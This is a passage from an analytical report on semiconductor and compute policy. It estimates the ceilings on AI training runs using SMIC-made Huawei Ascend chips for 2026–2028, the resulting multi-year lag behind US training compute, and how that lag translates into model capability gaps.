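| Total | 1,500,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

If TSMC made the dies in all the 910Cs, the SMIC-made total would be 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Both totals are upper limits on the computation the chips could do, and neither is close to a workable plan. Huawei will not finish the last of these chips until December, so the run would take place in 2027. Many of the 950PRs are plug-in cards with slow links. At Meta's failure rate, a synchronised cluster of 1.5 million chips would have a failure every two minutes. A developer would have to train on many separate groups of chips and merge their updates, which nobody has tried near this scale.

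The bound would be much higher if memory were not in short supply. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. At a 35% yield, 60,000 wafers a month would supply about 15 million Ascend 950s a year after packaging losses, ten times Huawei's estimated output, but most of those chips would have no memory.

More than 1,000 supernodes built with the older 910C chip are in service, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Together they could complete a BF16 run of about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but they belong to many owners, and TSMC probably made most of their dies.

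Tom's Hardware's *Despite US sanctions, China has enough AI processors* reports SemiAnalysis's view that China has enough processors to build the world's most powerful training cluster. That count includes Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, so it doesn't conflict with a much lower limit for SMIC-made Ascends.

A strictly domestic run would be smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. If they all trained one model for 100 days, they would reach 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. One developer with 25,000 of them would reach 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of Kimi K3's run.

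Even that may be optimistic, since CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, according to Tom's Hardware. If domestic HBM were unavailable, the alternative would be the 950PR, provided that its memory is Chinese. Fifty thousand 950PRs could do 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if memory bandwidth did not slow them down. If it cut their speed by 13% to 31%, they would do 2.8 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. These estimates assume that Huawei installs the chips in training servers.

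### Ceilings for 2026, 2027 and 2028

The largest realistic run depends on how many chips one developer could have in place at a given date. The estimates below are for clusters that exist at the end of each year, so the runs would finish three to six months later.

At the end of 2026, a developer might have between 10,000 and 80,000 950DTs, with a middle value of 25,000. The high figure is a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of the year's output. The known clusters are much smaller. The first one built on 950DTs began operating only in mid-November, according to ServerNews. Its budget would buy at most 1,750 chips, which could do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 180 days.

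For the end of 2027, the range is 30,000 to 256,000 chips, with a middle figure of 75,000. The high figure applies if Huawei fills its SuperCluster and lets one developer use all of it. Epoch AI's directory of data centres gives some support for the middle figure. It lists a Huawei building in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI assumes that these will be 950DTs and that the racks will be about 76% full, so the building would hold roughly 76,000 chips.

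DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would more than double the middle figure, but they may not arrive in time. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that the data centre could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028.

By the end of 2028, the 960DT should be the main training chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents that year with domestic HBM. At its announced FP8 speed, a 960DT equals about one H100, so that output would be nearly a million chips. A single developer might have 50,000 to 300,000 of them, with a middle estimate of 125,000. Smuggled memory would increase the supply, while low yields at CXMT would reduce it.

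The other factors also have ranges, so the next table starts from the middle case for the end of 2027, which gives 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Low, middle and high values | Low result (FLOP) | High result (FLOP) | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000; 75,000; 256,000 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 8.5 |
| Days | 70; 100; 180 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
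| Peak FP8 speed, trillion FLOP/s | 804; 919; 2,000 | 6.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 |
| MFU in FP8 | 10%; 18%; 25% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| Uptime share | 45%; 65%; 85% | 4.8 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 |

The number of chips affects the result by far the most. A developer that doubled its chip allocation would gain more than one that raised its MFU from the middle to the high value. The high value for chip speed assumes that the developer gets 960DTs instead of 950DTs in 2027, which would require large deliveries soon after the 960DT launches.

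Multiplying all the high values together gives 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, and multiplying all the low ones gives 7 × 10^24. Neither outcome is likely, because every factor would have to turn out well or badly at once. A fairer range comes from treating the factors as independent, so that the logarithm of the combined change is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of each factor's gain or loss. The same method gives the following ceilings for the other two years.

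| Cluster in place at the end of | Low (FLOP) | Middle (FLOP) | High (FLOP) | Every factor low | Every factor high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^27 |

For 2026, the highest chip speed is that of the best 950DT, 1,034 trillion FLOP/s. For 2028, the low chip speed assumes the developer is still using 950DTs.

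The factors are not fully independent. Larger clusters fail more often, so a developer is less likely to have both many chips and high uptime, which narrows the true range. But a developer with skilled engineers may do well on both MFU and uptime, which widens it. The chip counts are also judgements, because no source reports how many 950DTs each developer has. The ceilings are therefore accurate to within a factor of two at best.

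The middle ceiling grows about 3.6-fold between the 2027 and 2028 dates. If it grows steadily, a developer could start a 10^26 FLOP run around April 2028 and finish it that summer. In the high case, a large enough cluster could exist in early 2027. A 10^27 FLOP run exceeds the high ceiling through the end of 2028.

### What developers are likely to train

The largest runs that Chinese developers have completed on Ascends, including LongCat-2.0, took about 10^25 FLOP and probably used dies from TSMC. No developer is known to have completed a large run on 950DTs. A K3-sized run on 50,000 SMIC-made chips could physically finish within a few months, but it would be the largest yet on Ascends and probably the first large one on SMIC dies.

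Developers will probably stay below the ceiling. DeepSeek does not currently plan to train on the 950DT, and Cunningham believes that it and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. The first large run on any new cluster also tends to be inefficient. If 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for a model of K3's quality, a developer with spare chips may get more from experiments and reinforcement learning than from a longer pre-training run.

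A 100-day run has to start by late September 2027 to finish that year. The middle ceiling will then be between 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, its level in December 2026, and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, its level in December 2027. The largest run completed on SMIC-made chips by the end of 2027 will therefore most likely use between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP that year is possible, but it would take an unusually large allocation of chips and a developer willing to risk the run on a system that nobody has yet proved at that scale.

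## How many years behind US training runs this leaves China

A developer that can use only SMIC-made Ascends is about four years behind US developers in the size of the run it could attempt. The lag between finished runs is shorter, about two years, mainly because the Chinese accelerators in those runs probably contained dies from TSMC. Both figures depend on estimates of US runs, which have become harder to make as developers disclose less.

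### The largest known US runs

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known.

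Training compute grew 23-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok 3, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also estimates fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020, with a range of four to six. McGuire gives a rate of 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

The record for training compute has barely risen since Grok 3, but this is weak evidence that US runs have stopped growing, because there are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five US developers, but those totals cover research and serving users as well as training, so they don't show the size of any one run.

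US developers have also had reasons to hold back from larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by putting more computing into post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies were spending heavily on experiments to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considers such tests essential before a company commits to a long and costly pre-training run.

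### What the largest US sites could train

The size of US data centres is better documented than the size of US runs, because analysts can estimate it from satellite images and building permits. The table applies the middle FP8 values from the Chinese ceiling, an MFU of 18% and an uptime share of 65%, to Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026. In 100 days, one H100-equivalent would do

1.979 × 10^15 × 0.18 × 0.65 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP

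| Site | Main user or owner | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft and OpenAI | 769,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 1.1 × 10^26, in BF16 |

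Colossus 2 could complete a run about 130 times as large as the middle estimate of China's ceiling for the end of 2026, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This comparison assumes equal efficiency, which probably understates the US figure, since Nvidia systems appear to be one and a half to two times as efficient as Huawei's. But it also assumes 65% uptime, which is generous for a site this large. If Colossus 2 contained only B300s, it would have about 580,000 of them, and at Meta's failure rate one would fail and stop a synchronised run every five minutes.

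Operators can also divide a site among several users and jobs rather than use it all for one model, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It says that about a fifth of its power estimates are likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. But a single site isn't a firm upper limit on a training run either. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters.

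Horinger is the best-documented large Ascend site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it contains 910Bs and 910Cs, so most of its dies probably came from TSMC and it doesn't count towards the SMIC-made ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, or about 5.5% using the newer estimate for Colossus 2.

### The lag in completed runs

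In April 2025, 2.1 years after GPT-4's release, Huawei described Pangu Ultra, the first known training run of 10^25 FLOP on Chinese accelerators. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, a run of about the same size, came 3.3 years after GPT-4.

The lag depends heavily on the size of training run chosen for the comparison. GPT-4's run was about twice as large as either Chinese run, and no known run on Chinese accelerators had matched it by December 2026. The lag at that size, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore at least 3.7 years and will keep growing until a developer completes such a run.

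No one has completed a large training run on SMIC-made chips, so the lag can't yet be measured. If the first such runs finish at the end of 2027 and use between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, they would be 4.2 to 4.8 years behind the US trend, which passed those sizes between March and October 2023.

### The lag in feasible runs

A second way to estimate the lag is to find when a US site could first have completed a run as large as the Chinese ceiling. Epoch AI dates each increase in the largest site's computing power. Google had a site of 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, xAI's first Colossus reached 100,000 in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and the record was 760,000 in May 2026. The record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

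The next table shows how many H100-equivalents could do each middle-ceiling run in 100 days, and the corresponding date on Epoch AI's trend line. The last column shows the same calculation for the high and low ceilings.

| Chinese cluster in place at the end of | Middle ceiling (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | When the US trend reached that size | Lag in years | Lag with high and low ceilings |
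|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 12,000 | November 2022 | 4.1 | 3.0–5.1 |
| 2027 | 7.0 × 10^25 | 35,000 | October 2023 | 4.2 | 2.9–5.3 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 125,000 | November 2024 | 4.1 | 3.2–5.3 |

The first two US dates are less certain than the third because they come from extending the trend back before August 2024, when Epoch AI's series begins. GPT-4 provides a check on them. OpenAI had finished training it, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by March 2023, so the company must already have had a suitable cluster in 2022 or very early 2023.

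The comparison is slightly unfair to China because it compares the chips one Chinese developer could reserve with all the chips at a US site. If a US developer could use only half of its largest site, the US dates would be seven months later and the lag would fall to about 3.6 years.

### The lag from a growth rate

The third method converts today's gap into time:

lag = log(ratio) / log(yearly growth)

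If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap is a lag of log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years. The table shows how the lag varies with the gap and the growth rate.

| Gap | Ratio | Lag at 5-fold growth | At 4.2-fold | At 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Grok 4 compared with Pangu Ultra | 47 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Colossus 2 compared with the Chinese ceiling for the end of 2026 | 130 | 3.0 years | 3.4 years | 4.1 years |

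The gap between Colossus 2 and the Chinese ceiling should be converted to years using the growth rate of the largest sites, 3.3-fold a year, rather than the fivefold rate for completed runs, which became larger partly because they lasted longer. The 3.3-fold rate gives 4.1 years, the same as the dates do.

The compute used in the largest training runs may no longer be growing fivefold a year. If it had kept that pace after Grok 3, the largest run would have reached about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, nearly three times what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. Either growth has slowed, or the largest runs now use several sites or last much longer than 100 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and expects growth to slow after 2027 if developers reach the practical limit on run length and don't compensate by adding chips faster.

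### Why the answers differ

Whether China is two or four years behind depends mostly on where the dies come from. The Horinger site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, two years after the first US site of that size. That is close to the lag between GPT-4 and Pangu Ultra. Horinger and Pangu Ultra both depend on 910-series chips. A developer limited to SMIC-made chips has to start again with a small supply of 950DTs, which adds about two years.

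DeepSeek and Moonshot prefer to train on Nvidia hardware, so completed Chinese runs are weak evidence of how large a run they could attempt on Ascends if they had to. US developers may also have kept their largest runs secret. If one of them completed a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, it would have used 280 times as much compute as Pangu Ultra, instead of 47 times, and the growth formula would give a lag of 3.5 years instead of 2.4.

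Chinese developers can also get foreign-made chips, so none of these figures measures their lag on all the chips available to them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. It also estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States.

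### Whether the lag will grow by 2028

In the middle case, the largest feasible Chinese run stays about four years behind the largest feasible US run through 2028. The Chinese maximum grows roughly threefold in 2027 and 3.6-fold in 2028, about as fast as US sites grew when they passed the same sizes. To cut the lag at the end of 2028 by one year, a Chinese developer would need about 410,000 Ascend 960DTs, compared with 125,000 in the middle case and 300,000 in the high case.

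The production figures look worse for China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is just under 4% of that. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The drop from 4% to 1% occurs because the 4% figure includes chips with memory from any source, while the 1% figure includes only those with Chinese HBM. If only chips with Chinese HBM are counted in both years, Huawei's output is forecast to rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028.

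Epoch AI breaks that ratio into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

China closes most of the gap in memory, but Nvidia does far more arithmetic per gigabyte as it moves to faster chips. Huawei does better on total memory bandwidth, where its share rises from 1.4% to 3.2%, but bandwidth helps more with generating text than with pre-training. These forecasts are uncertain, particularly because Nvidia has not finalized the memory for its 2028 chips, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

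McGuire forecast a decline in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, using assumed chip counts instead of a memory model. In his aggressive case, Huawei produces 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median case, the figure falls to 1% by 2027. The two analyses agree on the size of the gap, but they rely on much of the same public information about both companies' plans.

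Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to approach the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use, and Epoch AI expects that twofold difference to last through 2030. Huawei will therefore have to get most of its planned gains from larger dies or more dies in each package.

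China's lag in training runs could differ from its four-year lag in chips. Matching the 100,000 H100s that xAI had in September 2024 would take about 215,000 950DTs, nearly three times the 75,000 in the middle case for the end of 2027.

### The case for a faster catch-up

Epoch AI found that the gap in 16-bit speed between the best Western and Chinese chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025, and that memory bandwidth was growing faster on Chinese chips. This supports the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has said of China, "We're very, very close." But the 2025 comparison used the 910C. The 950DT is slower than the 910C, and the gap between it and Nvidia's B300 is about fivefold.

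In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, leonliao argues that analysts should judge whole systems rather than single chips, because China can combine weaker chips through larger supernodes, optical networks, shared memory and better software. Software could improve quickly. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers, forced to use Ascend chips, expose faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei uses what it learns to improve the software and its next chips.

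Such improvements would raise MFU and uptime but would not supply more chips. The table converts several favourable changes into time, based on US sites growing 3.3-fold a year.

| Change | Increase in the largest run | Reduction in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| MFU in FP8 rises from 18% to 25% | 1.4 times | 0.3 years |
| Uptime share rises from 65% to 85% | 1.3 times | 0.2 years |
| One developer gets all 320,000 950DTs made in 2026 instead of 25,000 | 13 times | 2.1 years |
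| Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, and the developer's share of chips stays the same | 11 times | 2.0 years |

Concentrating the chips in one project would shorten the lag more than any other option in the table that requires no new supply. It would help because US computing is divided among many users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. A Chinese state project could therefore reduce the lag to about two years for one run. But other Chinese developers would get none of that year's 950DTs, and the gain could not be repeated because the project would already have all the chips. Smuggling could have a similar effect, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

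Legal imports would help Chinese developers more than any of this. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s sold there in 2026 would provide more computing power than China's own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Such sales would shorten China's overall lag but wouldn't change what SMIC-made chips can do. They might also delay large training runs on Ascends by giving developers a better alternative.

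For the longer term, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of logic. Huawei reports that a partly folded phone chip in 2026 packed 54% more transistors into the same area and used 41% less power. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process with 5-nanometre-class dies. China has an experienced packaging industry, and US controls don't cover most of the tools that bond the layers.

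Stacking large AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips. If each die has a 35% chance of working and the factory bonds whole wafers without first selecting good dies, only 12% of two-layer stacks will work. AI chips also produce far more heat. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked logic on a denser process in 2028. LogicFolding therefore cannot reduce the lag before 2030, and by then Nvidia would already be using a similar method.

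China may also gain if the United States runs short of electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy, but the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Planned US sites are still getting larger. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have about 2.3 gigawatts for computing equipment in 2028, nearly twice what Colossus 2 has now.

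A US slowdown would immediately reduce the ratio between the two countries' largest runs, but the lag in years would not shrink until much later. The middle Chinese ceiling at the end of 2028 only matches what a US site could do in late 2024, and US developments after 2026 can't change that date. If US growth slowed in 2027 and China were four years behind, the lag would not begin to shrink until about 2031.

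## What the compute gap means for model capability

On most broad measures in 2026, the best Chinese models matched American models that were four to ten months old, even though the size of feasible training runs lagged by four years. Developers with fewer chips can still use the latest training methods, and Chinese developers have trained most of their strongest models at least partly on Nvidia chips, which the four-year figure excludes.

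### Algorithmic progress as a multiplier

Better methods let a developer train an equally good model with less computation. Analysts often treat them as a multiplier:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces as good a model as a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have a year earlier.

Estimates of this progress range from about 3 to 60 times a year. Epoch AI's threefold figure, which it used to calculate the longest worthwhile run, is at the low end. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. The estimates differ partly because analysts count different things. Some count only improvements to pre-training, while others compare the compute used to train two models with the same test scores, which also captures gains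 from better data, reinforcement learning and copying from stronger models.

Estimating how fast training methods improve by comparing pairs of models can give absurd results. By Epoch AI's estimates, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched the three-month-older Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the training compute. At that pace, methods would improve several thousandfold a year. The comparison mostly shows that one developer trained more efficiently than the other.

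### Converting a compute gap into months

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and never gets more. Better methods alone would let it match the leader's present model after

12 × log(gap) / log(yearly algorithmic progress) months

With threefold progress, that is 12 × log 10 / log 3 ≈ 25 months. With 60-fold progress, it is about 7.

This is the time needed to match a model that already exists. The leader can use the same methods on ten times as much compute, so the gap remains tenfold and the leader keeps moving ahead. To estimate how far behind the smaller developer is, one has to find when the leader last had the same effective compute. The leader had fewer chips in the past, but it also had worse methods, so that date is more recent than the compute lag suggests:

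months behind = 12 × log(gap) / (log(yearly compute growth) + log(yearly algorithmic progress))

In the table, compute is assumed to grow 3.3-fold a year, the rate for the largest US sites. The 130-fold gap is between Colossus 2 and the middle Chinese ceiling for the end of 2026.

| Compute gap | Algorithmic progress per year | Months to match today's leader through methods alone | Months behind if both use the same methods |
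|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 25 | 12 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 12 | 8 |
| 10-fold | 60-fold | 7 | 5 |
| 130-fold | 3-fold | 53 | 25 |
| 130-fold | 10-fold | 25 | 17 |
| 130-fold | 60-fold | 14 | 11 |

A developer limited to SMIC-made chips would be about one to two years behind the leader in capability if both had equally good methods and trained the largest model they could.

A developer with less compute may also have worse training methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute in larger runs. Developers also need compute to test new ideas, so a shortage of chips can slow algorithmic progress. Copying a rival's published method avoids some of that testing, but a new training run still takes months.

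### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this scale by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed models by about four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. The four-month figure uses a lenient test, under which an open model has caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. The average gap in scores is 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is about seven months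 of progress.

Private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, show a larger gap between open and closed models than public ones do. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compares the dates when open and closed models first reached the same scores. The result is much the same when only Chinese open models are counted. Developers may be tuning open models to public tests, which would inflate their scores. But outside companies often run the open models in private tests, and faults in those companies' set-ups could exaggerate the gap.

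The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), also found a fairly long lag when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, came closer to the frontier. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score weighted towards coding and agent tasks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, with a range of 153.9 to 158.2. The 155.5 score puts K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

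K3 was weaker in some specialised areas. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a six-to-seven-month lag in this area in October 2026, when the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

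| Comparison | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models since 2023, Epoch AI | ECI | 7 on average; range 4–14 |
| Open and closed models, January–May 2026, Epoch AI | ECI | 4; 6 on a stricter test |
| Open and closed models, *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Open and closed models, *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | Set of benchmarks | About 8 |
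| Kimi K3, scaling01 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Open and closed models, October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking tasks | 6–7 |

These lags are relative to the best models US developers had released, so they don't account for any stronger models kept in-house. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 when K3 came out.

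K3's lag is shorter than its training compute suggests. Cunningham estimates that K3 used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a twentieth of Grok 4's total. With threefold algorithmic progress, the formula would put K3 16 months behind, but its ECI score implies about five. A five-month lag corresponds to a 2.6-fold compute gap. The US models closest to K3 may have used much less pre-training compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, for instance, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.8 times K3's. Moonshot may also have gained from methods that the compute estimate leaves out.

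### Sparse models, reinforcement learning and distillation

Mixture-of-experts models, often called sparse models, can store more knowledge without doing more arithmetic on each token. K3 activates less than 4% of its parameters at a time, but the chips have to hold all of them. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of K3 takes up 2.8 TB, the memory of about 20 to 30 Ascend 950DTs, which have 96 to 144 GB each. A sparse design reduces arithmetic but still needs a lot of memory and a fast network, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many training chips Huawei can make.

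Moonshot also spent far more compute on K3 than on its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of Cunningham's figure for K3. Combined with the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot claims, this gives a 20-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the increase came from extra compute. Moonshot seems to think that pre-training size still matters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports the company's argument that open-model developers had made rapid progress with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but had barely increased the size of their models and training data.

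Reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal without another pre-training run. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a quarter as much as V4-Pro. Cunningham relays DeepSeek's claim that, after more post-training, the V4-Flash version released in late July 2026 substantially outperformed April's V4-Pro preview on several agent and coding benchmarks. But DeepSeek can give V4-Pro the same extra training, and a US developer can give it to an even larger model.

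Distillation usually means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. The table gives scores reported by Epoch AI for R1 and for Alibaba's smaller Qwen models distilled from R1.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
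| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Shrinking a model harms its mathematical ability much less than its scientific knowledge. Distillation can therefore appear to save far more compute on a narrow test than on a broad one. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

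Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of distilling from its models on an industrial scale. The accusation comes from a competitor, and it doesn't establish how much K3 gained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did relatively badly on hacking tasks. This is plausible because a model can copy only the skills that appear in the answers it sees. US developers can also limit distillation by keeping their best models private.

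### Compute for experiments and for users

The size of the largest possible run is weak evidence of how much compute a developer has for other work. Epoch AI finds that AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can copy many ideas from abroad. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two combined.

Post-training has grown too. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Moonshot ran K3's reinforcement learning in 51 million small virtual machines, where the model could practise tasks. After the launch, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of compute.

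Finding enough compute for experiments and serving users is likely to be a greater obstacle on SMIC-made chips than the final run. The middle estimate of the ceiling for the end of 2026 is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the size of K3's run. It assumes 25,000 950DTs working for 100 days. If the final run uses a fifth of the programme's compute, the same cluster would need 500 days to develop the model, even if it served no users. At 14 points a year, the leading ECI score would rise by about 19 points in that time, more than twice the average gap between open and closed models. A developer could shorten the programme by running experiments on other chips.

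More compute could also speed up research, because developers with more chips can run more copies of their best models as research assistants. Epoch AI describes the present gains as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expects them to grow within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### What models trained on Chinese chips can do

The measured lags are mostly those of developers with access to Nvidia hardware, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. K3's results therefore don't show that a developer could train an equally good model on Ascend chips.

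LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained entirely on domestic chips, is better evidence. The model is close to the frontier in Meituan's own table, where it scores 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan measured LongCat's scores itself but took most of the other models' coding scores from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ.

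Independent results for Meituan's LongCat are weaker than the company's own. Artificial Analysis scored the model at 78.0% on GPQA, where Meituan reports 88.9%, and at 33.5 on its overall index, according to LLMBase, a model-comparison site. Opper, a company that provides access to AI models, later listed LongCat at 19.7 on the index, 186th of 633 models. LongCat's scores on the individual tests were the same or slightly higher in that listing, so Artificial Analysis probably changed how it calculates the index. Cunningham places LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, below the leading models.

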